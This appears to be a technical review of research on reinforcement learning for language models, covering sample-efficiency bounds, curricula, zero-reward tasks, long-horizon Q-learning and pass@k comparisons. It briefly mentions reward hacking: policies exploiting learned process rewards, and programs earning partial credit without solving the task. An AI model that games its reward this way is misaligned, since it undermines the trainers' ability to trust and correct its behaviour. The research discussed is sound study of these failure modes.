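With k = 10 options for each of N = 20 tokens, blind guessing with outcome rewards takes k^N = 10^20 checks on average to find one correct answer. At a million checks per second, that is about three million years. With process rewards, guessing takes k × N = 200 checks. The table shows how the comparison changes when the base model is better than a blind guesser.

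| Chance of the right next token | Average checks with outcome rewards | Average checks with process rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (blind guessing) | 10^20 | 200 |
| 50% | about 1 million | 40 |
| 90% | 8 | 22 |

At 90%, process rewards take more checks than outcome rewards, although each check covers a shorter piece of text. Their advantage is large only when the model is unlikely to get the whole answer right by itself.

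These figures are for finding a single answer, and training a policy takes more checks. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that about (kN + 1/ε)/γ² checks are enough, compared with (k^N + 1/ε)/γ² for outcome rewards in the worst case. If γ and ε are both 0.05, these come to 88,000 and about 4 × 10^22. Both expressions leave out constants and logarithms, which can be substantial. In this example, the algorithm allows up to 80 tries per token, or 1,600 for the whole answer, instead of 200. These increases are still far too small to close the gap of 17 orders of magnitude between the two expressions.

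The proof assumes accurate process rewards, and the researchers leave open how a learner could obtain them efficiently. In practice, some of the difficulty therefore moves from finding the answer to judging the steps. It can be hard to tell whether a half-finished proof will succeed, however promising or odd it looks. DeepSeek avoided learned process rewards because policies had found ways to exploit them.

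### Returning to a half-finished answer

Training can take exponentially many attempts partly because every attempt starts at the first token. A language model can easily be given the first half of an answer and continue from there, but standard training methods sample whole answers from the prompt. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) isolates the effect of where sampling starts.

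Rege's example is a hidden path of H tokens. On the path, the base model slightly prefers the correct next token. After one mistake, it gives every token the same probability, so the rest of the attempt reveals nothing about the path. If the correct token has probability q at each step, a learner that always starts from the beginning needs at least 1/(3q^(H−1)) attempts to identify the last token reliably. Showing the learner the base model's full list of probabilities at every step it visits doesn't help, because it still has to reach the informative part of the path.

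A learner that can return to a partial answer samples the next token many times, keeps the most frequent one and continues. With two options, q = 0.6 and 50 tokens, Rege's formula gives about 17,300 single-token samples for a 95% chance of recovering the whole path. Starting over each time would take at least 25 billion attempts. Rege then extends the result to training with outcome rewards and a penalty for moving away from the base model, where being able to return to partial answers again removes the need for exponentially many samples.

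Foster and colleagues find a similar benefit when the learner can restart from partial answers. The amount of sampling needed then depends on the largest ratio of probabilities for a single token, which may be 2 when the ratio for the whole answer is 2^H. The learner needs a reward only for the complete answer. Foster and colleagues assume, however, that the target policy's preferences at every token follow a simple formula in known features, so that what the learner discovers after one partial answer applies to others.

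Restarting therefore exploits information that is already in the base model's probabilities but rarely produces a whole correct answer. On Rege's path, the base model favors the correct token at every step. If it gave the tokens equal probability, sampling the next one a million times would not show which was correct.

### Successes that teach nothing

A high success probability doesn't guarantee learning either. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a chain-following task. The prompt lists the links of two separate n-point chains in any order and names a starting point. The model moves from point to point until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns a reward if that chain is the one it started on.

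Researchers have proved, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with a fixed number of layers can't always answer in one step, so it has to write out intermediate points. A model can earn the reward by following the links forward, which is the obvious method, or by wandering back and forth along the right chain.

At the start of training, the model is only slightly more likely to move forward than backward, and it sometimes jumps to the other chain. When the starting point is far from the end, it almost always makes a long jump before finishing. After such a jump it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so about half of its attempts earn a reward. Those rewards give almost no information about whether moving forward was a good idea, because the jump removes the effect of the earlier steps.

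Easy examples solve this, because from a starting point two steps from the end, moving forward clearly raises the chance of a reward. If a fixed share of the training examples start within a fixed distance of the end, training time grows only with the square of n, and the model learns to move forward at every step with a probability as close to one as required. It also succeeds from starting points it never saw in training. If no examples start in the last part of the chain, say the last tenth, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

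The useful part of the signal is exponentially small, and the proof uses the exact average update, so bad luck in sampling doesn't explain the failure. The average number of attempts needed for a first success, 1/p, can therefore badly underestimate how long learning takes when a model can be right for reasons unrelated to its method.

The theorem covers a single-layer network with no nonlinear attention, and it assumes that the easy and hard examples form two separate bands. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this separation comes from their method of proof, since learning also worked in experiments with examples of intermediate difficulty.

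They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, to solve systems of arithmetic equations. Each problem had a complexity level, and the test used level 15. The model scored 52.9% after training on level 15 alone and 96.2% after training on an even mixture of levels 1 to 15. After training on a mixture of only levels 1 to 10, it still scored 91.6%. In another experiment, they held the number of levels, the share of hardest problems and the training budget constant, and easy problems still helped.

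Training on hard problems alone made some progress, although the theorem might lead one to expect none, but it levelled off well short of the other results. The experiment supports the idea that easy problems can teach a method that works on harder ones. It is less informative about tasks whose harder versions need a different method, because here the same procedure works at every level.

### Where real training departs from the proofs

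Assuming that only one sequence is correct usually overstates the barrier. A verifier that checks only the final number accepts any reasoning that leads to it. If 10^15 of the 10^20 possible sequences in the earlier example were acceptable, random guessing would succeed on average once in 100,000 attempts. However, some of those sequences reach the right number by bad reasoning, and training would reinforce them too.

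The choice of data matters even more. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove their lower bound using prompts whose answers are drawn independently at random and whose features don't overlap, so learning one answer doesn't help the model with any other. But mathematics and programming problems share methods, so practice on one can raise the success probability on another. A model might then get past the barrier in stages, with each group of problems raising its chance of success on the next. The chain task is only a partial example of this. The model learns a step from easy starting points that also works from hard ones, but it was already earning a reward on about half of its attempts at the hard ones. DeepSeek's gains on the AIME are also hard to explain without some transfer between problems.

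The effect of freezing the features is less certain. Real training normally adjusts all the layers of a network, so a model may learn features that connect problems it used to treat as unrelated, which would help it get past the barrier. But the guarantees for SpannerSampling and for policy gradients no longer apply once the features change. Foster and colleagues point to some evidence that networks behave during this stage of training almost as if their features were fixed, in which case the simplification does little harm. Freezing the features doesn't cause the barrier, because no learner can find a pattern in random answers, and the lower bound of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu covers learners of every kind.

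Some of the assumptions behind these results make learning look easier than it is. The margin condition guarantees that one set of weights gets every prompt right, and the verifier is assumed never to make a mistake. Open-ended work often has neither a clear standard of success nor a reliable verifier, so training can reinforce bad answers. Verifier errors matter most when correct answers are rare. If one attempt in 10,000 is correct and the verifier wrongly accepts one bad attempt in 1,000, about ten of every eleven rewards go to wrong answers.

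## Controlled experiments on tasks without early successes and on longer tasks

The proofs don't establish how a real language model behaves when it never succeeds at the start. Researchers have tested this with puzzles whose difficulty they can set exactly. Some models went from no successes to near-perfect scores, but only after practice on related easier tasks or with a reward for partly correct results. In other experiments, the learner learned from recorded data, so it didn't have to search for successes, but it still had serious difficulty with long tasks.

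### A graph search with no first success

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, a path-finding task on star-shaped graphs. Each graph has ten branches leaving a central point, and each path from the centre to a tip contains ten points. The prompt lists every link and names the centre and one tip. The model must write out the path between them, and it earns a reward only if the whole path is right.

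Only ten paths leave the centre, so a model that picked one at random and copied it out correctly would succeed once in ten attempts on average. Because Qwen never succeeded during training, its difficulty was probably in following any branch through the list without a mistake, rather than in choosing among the paths.

Ordinary training with a variant of GRPO failed, as one would expect when every attempt fails. The researchers then tried three methods that other teams had designed for rare rewards:

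- VinePPO splits an answer into steps and gives each step its own credit. It samples three continuations from the partial answer before a step and three from the partial answer after it. If more of the later ones succeed, the step gets credit.
- Progress Rewards works in a similar way, except that a different policy, called the prover, writes the continuations.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning asks for at least one correct answer among several, which should encourage the model to vary its answers.

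All three methods scored zero. Most runs lasted up to 1,000 updates or 24 hours on four graphics processors, but the researchers gave the first two methods about five times as long. The methods did work on a smaller graph with three branches and three points per path, where the model already succeeded about 20% of the time.

VinePPO and Progress Rewards are meant to supply process rewards, but they value a partial answer by how often its continuations succeed. When every continuation fails, all partial answers have a value of zero and no step gets credit. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning pushes very hard against wrong answers when failure is almost certain, and the model ended up repeating the same characters.

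The researchers also tried stronger provers for Progress Rewards, using two models that could already solve the ten-branch task about 65% and 85% of the time to write the continuations. About half of the steps received some credit with the first prover, and 60% did with the second. The model in training still scored zero, and it often filled its answers with repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers differed too much from the model. A weaker model may gain nothing from a partial answer that a stronger model can finish.

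### Easier examples of the right kind

Changes to the algorithm had failed, but the model learned the ten-branch task once the researchers made half of the training examples easier, with five branches and five points per path. They still used the plain GRPO variant with outcome rewards. The 65% prover had trained only on the five-branch graphs, so much of the skill carried over to the larger graphs without any practice on them.

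Two other kinds of easy example didn't help. When half of the graphs had two branches of five points, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, which fails when there are ten. When half of the graphs had five branches of two points, it learned to look up a single link and never learned to turn back from a wrong branch. In both cases the average reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half.

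A trainer often can't tell in advance which examples will help. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore mixed all four kinds of graph in equal shares, and the model learned all four. The useless examples did no lasting harm as long as the mix also included useful ones.

They suggest that practice on easier graphs teaches the model whole sequences of actions, such as following a branch to its tip and going back to the centre, so that it can then search over combinations of these sequences instead of individual tokens. The effect could be very large on this task, since a model that can reliably follow a branch has at least a one-in-ten chance of succeeding by guessing.

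The same method solves all of these graphs, unlike the prompts in the proof of the base model barrier, so a model with no measurable success on the hard task could get past the barrier. However, the experiment covers only one task and one small model, and training still requires some tasks on which the model succeeds at the start.

### Partial credit for wrong programs

A verifier can sometimes distinguish a nearly correct result from a hopeless one. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used this distinction to train a model on programming puzzles it had never solved. They adapted the puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured marks. The program can remove a mark from the front of the strip or add one at the end, and it must send the robot to the right destination. The researchers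 invented the programming language and the puzzles, so the model couldn't have seen the solutions.

In one family of puzzles, the program must accept strips that contain a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, another small model, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If that means all 12,800 attempts failed, its average success probability was below about 1 in 4,300, at 95% confidence.

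The researchers then trained the model on 742 other puzzles from the family. When they rewarded only programs that passed every test, it made no progress. When they instead rewarded each program by the share of tests it passed, that share rose for about 100 updates and then stopped rising, and fewer than one program in 10,000 was fully correct. This is possibly because a program can pass many tests without solving the puzzle. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test in which rejection is the right answer.

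Using the two rewards one after the other worked much better. The model first trained on the share of tests passed, as a warm-up, and then only on whether the program passed them all. For about 450 updates after the switch, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. Then the rate rose sharply, and the trained model solved nearly all of the test puzzles. Researchers call this kind of sudden jump after a long period without visible progress "grokking".

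Each update used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts, so the wait lasted about 346,000 attempts. Even if only one program in 1,000 was correct during that time, about half of the updates or more would have included a success. The warm-up therefore only had to make complete solutions common enough for the outcome reward to work, rather than teach the model to solve the puzzles.

Partial credit helped here because the verifier could compare two wrong programs. If one passes three tests out of ten and the other passes six, the second gets a higher score although neither is correct. On the star graphs, the credit for a step depended on a complete success further on, so there was nothing to compare until one occurred. The test score also measures the model's own program, which avoids the mismatch between a model and its prover. Prakash and Buvanesh might have got further with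 a reward that counted the correct points on a path before the first mistake, but they didn't test one.

Even with a finer score, a model may not learn to solve a task. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a fully correct program.

Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the warm-up with a curriculum. The model practised on basic puzzles, then on one of two about equally difficult intermediate families, and finally on the target family. It mastered the target family almost completely after practising matching patterns of colours, but its scores on the target stayed low after practising reading the colours as binary numbers. So an easier task has to share a method with the harder one to help, as the star graphs also suggest.

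Two further changes made the jump come sooner, but each had a drawback. Adding earlier successful answers to new groups slowed the final stage of learning. Showing the model which tests it had failed, and letting it continue, made training less stable.

### How far the new skill carries over

Sun and colleagues examined whether a model that masters one family of puzzles has learned a general method or something much narrower. The model had to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside a container and give the exact position of an object at a certain time. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 300 updates on six basic kinds of simulation, such as a rotating container or several balls, with 1,000 problems of each kind. The model could already solve some of the problems, so the researchers used outcome rewards from the start. After about 200 updates, its success rate on the training problems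 jumped to around 70%.

| Test problems | Fully correct programs after training |
|---|---|
| Same kinds and same difficulty | 70–85% |
| Same kinds, slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Same kinds, moderately harder | 15–50% |
| Same kinds, much harder | under 10% |
| New combinations of practised features | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new motion | near 0% |

The result for new combinations is impressive because the model had solved almost none of them before training. Sun and colleagues point out that combining skills is fairly easy in code, since a programmer can often join the code for a moving container to the code for gravity without inventing anything. The last row covers cases such as a ball whose starting position and speed make it repeat the same path forever. Sun and colleagues think such cases require the model to discover a new principle, and training did not visibly improve its performance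 on them.

These results support a middle position on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything new. The Manufactoria model acquired an ability that hadn't appeared in 128 attempts per puzzle, and its jump to almost 100% is hard to explain by a rare ability already in the base model. But the new ability stayed close to what the model had practised, and the researchers had to supply a signal that led towards it.

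### Long tasks made from short ones

A curriculum can also go from short tasks to long ones. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built one by chaining problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, so that each problem uses the answer to the one before it.

In their example, the first problem is to find how much a babysitter earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour, which is $10. The second is to find how much more money a girl needs for a wallet that costs ten times that answer, or $100. She has half the price, and her relatives give her another $45, so she needs $5. The third is to find how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends two friends a letter twice a week and each letter has as many pages as the second answer. The verifier checks only the final answer, 5 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 1,040.

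Before training, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct solved 83% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 69% of chains of two problems and 57% of chains of three, but it solved only 35% and 20%. Chains evidently require additional skills, which Motwani and colleagues think include keeping track of earlier results and using them correctly later.

They trained the model for 200 updates on each length in turn, from one problem to five. The other methods in the table received the same amount of computation.

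| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| One length after another | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

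The curriculum nearly tripled accuracy on chains of four and five. Each stage also prepared the model for the next one. After training on chains of up to three, the model solved about 16% of chains of four without having trained on any.

Accuracy also rose on chains longer than any in training, from below 1% to between 2% and 4% on chains of six to eight problems. The curriculum-trained model still solved more chains than the original when both had 128 attempts at each, whereas a model trained only on single problems did not. Motwani and colleagues conclude that the curriculum taught new skills. Pass@k results can't establish that, but these do show that the curriculum made correct solutions to long chains much easier to find.

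Some of the improvement carried over to other tests. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on single GSM8K problems. On a set of logic problems, it rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while ordinary training lowered it to 12.4%. Accuracy on geometry fell from 3.7% to 2.6%.

The failure of the other training methods is harder to interpret. Direct training on chains of five had some rewards from the start, since the model already solved 3.6% of them. If all chains had been equally difficult, about 44% of groups of 16 attempts would have contained at least one success. Training on mixed lengths was worse than no training, and the success rate on chains of two fell from 35% to 13%. A shortage of successes can't explain that drop, so the comparison may partly reflect unstable training.

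### Why a length curriculum can take fewer attempts

Motwani and colleagues also prove, for a simplified learner, that a curriculum reduces the number of attempts from exponential to polynomial in the horizon. If q_j is the chance of getting step j right when all earlier steps are right, the chance of completing h steps is s_h = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_h.

Sampling makes each update noisy, and the ratio of useful signal to noise grows in proportion to N × s_h, where N is the number of attempts in the update and s_h is the chance of succeeding at a task of h steps. Training directly on the full horizon H therefore takes about 1/s_H attempts for one useful update, or about a million attempts for 20 steps with a 50% chance of success at each. Even without noise, the improvement from each update shrinks exponentially as H grows.

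The curriculum begins with one step and adds another only when the current one is reliable. An error rate of about ε = −ln(c)/H per step is low enough for the learner to complete all H steps with probability c. For a 50% chance of completing 20 steps, ε is about 3.5%. At that rate, the learner reaches each new step in at least half of its attempts, so it can learn whether its choices there affect the outcome.

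Near the end of each stage, the learner needs a number of attempts per update proportional to 1/ε, which grows linearly with H and is about 29 for the 20-step task. Constant factors could make the actual number much larger, but it no longer doubles with each added step. The total number of attempts is polynomial if the update for a step doesn't shrink too quickly as the step becomes reliable. Rewarding every correct step gives the same scaling, so shorter versions of a task can substitute for process rewards.

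The proof assumes that the learner has a reasonable chance of getting each new step right when it starts training on that step. If it almost never gets step 12 right, the curriculum stops there. The proof also assumes that each step has its own parameters in the model and that the learner doesn't forget earlier steps. The trainer must have a verifier for every shorter version of the task.

The GSM8K experiment added another problem after 200 updates whether or not the model had mastered the current length, so it didn't follow the proof's rule for moving on. After practice on chains of two, for example, the model still got 44% of them wrong. The improvement shows that a rough schedule can help, but the experiment didn't test how the number of attempts grows on much longer tasks. In a separate comparison, training with fewer long chains and more short ones could reach similar accuracy but used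 more computation.

### Long plateaus and sudden gains

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a curriculum even if nobody puts the tasks in order. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse how this happens. Their learner is a small, simplified transformer that receives a starting state and a list of L moves, and must apply the moves in order and report the final state. It can already apply any single move, but it must learn which move on the list to use at each step. It receives a reward only if the final state is right.

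With d possible states, a random guess is right with probability 1/d. Above a certain length, the untrained learner does no better than this, and its average update is exponentially small in L. Almost all the rewards it earns come from lucky guesses and contain hardly any information about which moves it should have used. Supervised training avoids this problem by showing the learner the correct state after every move.

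Huang and colleagues measure the learner's progress by a margin, Δ, the probability of the right next state minus that of an unrelated one. Once the learner clearly prefers the right move to the others on the list, its success rate exceeds guessing by roughly Δ^L, and the size of the update is proportional to Δ^L × (1 − Δ). The table applies these formulas to a list of 40 moves.

| Margin per step (Δ) | Success above guessing | Relative size of the update |
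|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 in 10^12 | 5 × 10^-13 |
| 0.80 | 0.01% | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 13% | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 67% | 0.007 |

Improving from 0.50 to 0.80 on each move has no visible effect on the success rate for 40-move lists, but improving from 0.80 to 0.99 raises it from almost zero to two in three. Steady progress on individual moves can therefore look like a long plateau followed by a sudden breakthrough. During the plateau, nearly all of this progress comes from practice on shorter lists.

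Short lists stop contributing too, because the factor 1 − Δ approaches zero as the learner masters them. If the next length is many times greater, the updates from the short lists almost disappear before those from the long ones become useful, so the plateau lasts a long time. If the next length is only two or three times greater, the periods when each gives useful updates overlap, and learning continues with much less delay. Huang and colleagues prove that plateaus are shorter in the second case by a factor that grows as a power of d.

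They tried this with a small network and two mixtures of list lengths. With lists of 5, 15 and 45 moves, the network progressed from each length to the next. With lists of 5 and 35 moves, its success rate on the 35-move lists stayed near zero throughout training.

They also trained language models to multiply numbers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got over 90% of products right within 100 updates when it practised only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. When it practised only on five-digit numbers, it still got none right after 1,000 updates. When it practised on a mixture of every length from three to nine digits, it learned the lengths one after another and solved some of the nine-digit problems. When the mixture had only three-, six- and nine-digit numbers, the plateaus were long and it never learned the nine-digit problems. This last result confirms the plateau, but the run ended before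 it could show whether a jump would have followed.

This analysis plausibly explains the 450-update wait in the Manufactoria experiment, although those puzzles differ in more than the number of steps. It fits the GSM8K chains less well. Lengths of one to five are close together, so a mixture should have produced steady progress, but Motwani and colleagues found that it made the model worse. Equal mixtures did work on the star graphs and in Ran-Milo and colleagues' equation experiment. The evidence that easier tasks help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a trainer must present them in order.

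### Long tasks without any search

A task's length can make it hard to learn even if the learner never has to find its own successes. Q-learning estimates the value of every action in every situation, meaning the total future reward if the learner takes that action and acts well afterwards. It can learn these values from recorded attempts, including attempts by other policies. If the records already contain all the behaviour the task requires, exploration is no longer an obstacle.

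After each recorded step, standard Q-learning moves the estimated value of the action towards the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next situation. Both estimates come from the same kind of network, so an error in the later estimate spreads to the earlier one, which adds an error of its own. These errors can build up from the end of the task to the beginning.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether much more data would overcome this. They used four simulated robot tasks: moving eight cubes into position, two versions of a puzzle in which pressing a button switches several lights, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. For each task they recorded up to a billion steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. They gave the learner exact positions instead of camera images and removed goals that the recordings might not have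 prepared it for.

None of the four standard methods tested could solve all four tasks, even with a billion steps, and all four failed completely on the task with eight cubes. As the data increased, scores often stopped rising well below 100%. A network about 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, took eight days to train and did somewhat better on some tasks but couldn't master them. Changing the settings and designs in nine other sets of tests didn't solve the problem either.

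The recordings seem to have been good enough. The standard methods solved versions of the tasks with fewer objects using recordings from the same program, and other methods made real progress on the full tasks with the same data.

To isolate the effect of length, Park and colleagues used combination locks with 256 to 4,096 states, where a wrong action sends the learner back to the start. They compared standard Q-learning with a version that adds up the rewards from 64 recorded steps before using a value estimate. In a lock of 4,096 states, this version passes information about the goal through 64 estimates instead of 4,096. As the lock got longer, standard Q-learning's performance fell faster than the 64-step version's, and its value estimates had larger errors.

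The same change helped on the robot tasks: the learner gained more from additional data and reached a higher final level. Splitting the work between two policies, one to choose an intermediate goal and one to work out how to reach it, also helped. SHARSA, a method that shortens the horizon for both the values and the policy, generally did best. No other kind of change helped across all the tasks.

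### How errors grow with the horizon

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) show in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* that if the final value is known exactly, the error in an earlier value is the sum of the one-step errors between that point and the end. If a typical one-step error is 0.1 and the task has 10,000 steps, the typical total is 0.1 × √10,000 = 10 when the errors are independent and average zero. The total is 1,000 when they all have the same sign. Training is designed to reduce one-step errors, so a learner can appear accurate during training and still have badly wrong values at the start of a long task.

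Adding up many recorded rewards at once reduces the number of errors in the sum, but it also introduces bias, because the recordings include bad actions. A good action that comes just before several bad ones looks worse than it is. This bias also grows with the horizon, so no fixed number of steps is best everywhere.

Xu and colleagues therefore let the number of steps in each sum vary. Their method continues along a recording only while the network scores the recorded action at least as high as the best of several alternatives. It did better than earlier methods on long robot tasks, even though most of its sums covered only one or a few steps.

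Another approach is to join estimates for two halves of a route. In tasks where the only aim is to reach a goal quickly, the value of a route through a midpoint is the product of the values of its two parts. According to *GTRL* (2026), standard updates must carry information back one step at a time, so the number needed grows in proportion to the length of the task. Joining halves can reduce this to the logarithm of the length in the best case. A task of 1,024 steps would then need about ten rounds of updates instead of 1,024. *Transitive RL* (2025) applies the idea to robot tasks of more than 1,000 steps and reports that it often beats earlier methods. The method needs a goal to reach, so it doesn't work for every kind of reward.

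Seohong Park estimates in the post *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that current Q-learning performs poorly on tasks of more than about 100 meaningful decisions, and that most ways of shortening the horizon help only by a constant factor. Park also notes that policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO are much less affected by this build-up, although their estimates are noisier. Since most reinforcement learning of language models uses those methods, the robot results are poor evidence that language models will fail at the same length. The results matter more for work such as robotics, where new attempts are slow and expensive and a learner has to learn as much as it can from old ones.

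### Larger models and less orderly tasks

The language models in these experiments were small, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, and most of the training runs were short. A model's size can determine whether it has any success on a task before training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to learn five-digit multiplication in 1,000 updates, but Qwen3-4B-Base, a larger and newer model, learned it under the same kind of training. Prakash and Buvanesh expect that harder graphs would stop larger models too, but they didn't test this.

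The tasks were also unusually well suited to a curriculum, because a program could produce as many examples as the researchers wanted, at any difficulty, and check every answer. Making a real task longer or harder may change it in other ways too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems may require rare skills that never appear in easy ones, and that their analysis doesn't cover planning or search. None of the experiments included a task with no known easier version.

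Prakash and Buvanesh also ruled out training on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. A developer whose model never succeeds at a task can pay experts to write some solutions, or collect them from a stronger model, and train on those first. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often developers would be stuck at a zero success rate in practice.

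## Language models compared before and after reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement learning runs start from a model that already succeeds occasionally. Training may teach the model new solutions, or it may only increase how often the model produces solutions it could already find. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and image-based problems, and argue that training only does the latter. Later studies dispute parts of this, and much of the disagreement is about how many attempts each model gets.

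### Curves that cross

For mathematics, the researchers compared four base models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7 to 32 billion parameters), with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, trained models known for strong AIME results. Every model received the same prompts, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The researchers drew between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem, depending on the test.

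With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. The base models improved faster as the number of attempts grew, and overtook the trained models somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem (k = 128). The two AIME specialists also lost their lead, which was initially up to nearly 30%. The programming results followed the same pattern, even though a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

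A made-up example shows how such curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of success on each of 100 problems. Training raises the chance to 90% on 60 of them and lowers it to 0.1% on the other 40. This raises the average score with one attempt from 2% to 54%. With 128 attempts, however, the base model solves about 92 problems and the trained model about 65. The curves cross at around 48 attempts. With 5,000 attempts, both models would solve practically everything, so the trained model can still solve the other 40 problems but needs far more attempts than the base model.

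The real models behaved similarly. On Minerva, training raised accuracy to nearly 100% on many problems, left fewer at 10% or 20%, and increased the number the model never solved. On the 2024 AIME, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the original had missed.

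Part of the loss comes from the sampling settings. Yue and colleagues sampled at a fairly low temperature of 0.6 and discarded the least likely tokens at each step, which together held about 5% of the probability. A trained model is more certain of its choices than the base model, so these settings remove more of its alternatives. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it solved slightly more problems but still fewer than the base model.

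### Whether the rare successes were real

A base model given hundreds of attempts might reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the answers to problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, 24 of the 25 such problems solved by the base model had at least one answer with sound reasoning, and 23 of 25 did for the trained model. On AIME, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained one. The base model's rare successes were therefore about as trustworthy as the trained model's.

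The standard for sound reasoning was not very strict, though. In one AIME solution printed as correct in the paper, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then later writes 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is right. The method is sound, so the example does show some ability, but the model also needed luck to earn the reward.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's answers. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. For two AIME problems, they drew 16 answers from each model and calculated the base model's perplexity for all of them. The trained model's answers had perplexities similar to those of the base model's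 more predictable answers.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, partly because it covers only two problems and partly because perplexity averages over every token, which can hide a few unlikely choices that matter. For example, a base model might give five crucial tokens in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 1% each and predict the rest easily. Those five tokens would raise the perplexity by only about 2%, yet the model would make all five choices only once in 10^10 attempts.

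### Six algorithms and a longer run

In their own training runs, Yue and colleagues applied six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, to Qwen2.5-7B. They trained on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested on another 821. They judged each algorithm by how far the trained model's score with one attempt fell short of the base model's score with 256. In their view, an ideal method would produce a model that solves in one attempt every problem the base model can solve in 256.

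The best algorithm solved 28.1% of the test problems at the first attempt, whereas the base model solved 69.1% within 256 attempts, so the gap was over 40 points for every algorithm. Even if the base model sets a ceiling, these methods are still far below it, and a better algorithm could improve a lot without discovering anything new.

The same runs are less clear about whether training narrows the range of problems a model can solve. With 256 attempts, the six trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of the test problems, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, an easier test, all six were slightly ahead of it. A clear loss appeared only when the researchers continued one of the runs, with GRPO:

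| Training with GRPO | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems. At 128 problems per step, the model had gone through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times by step 450, whereas DeepSeek's model was trained on each of its questions 1.6 times on average. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from training repeatedly on a small set of problems.

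Repeated training on the same problems can't fully explain why a base model overtakes its trained version when both get more attempts. Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on about 53,000 mathematics problems and went through the set only twice. In their tests, the base model still overtook the trained one with as few as 32 attempts.

Yue and colleagues suggest that training in both runs mainly reinforced what the base model already tended to write, because answers that differ much from its usual ones are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 slightly improved the trained model's results with many attempts, but the base model still overtook it.

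### Learning from a teacher

Distillation trains a model to imitate answers written by a stronger model. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and it solved far more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they allowed. They conclude that distillation can add new patterns of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can do.

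However, the teacher was a much larger network that had learned some of its skill through reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore can't rule out that trial and error sometimes produces new patterns, but it shows that a 7B model can learn more than it found in its own training run.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view. It cites *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve. It also cites work that finds real gains in correct reasoning when the score depends on the steps as well as the answer. Scoring the steps makes lucky guesses less likely to count when the model gets many attempts (large k).

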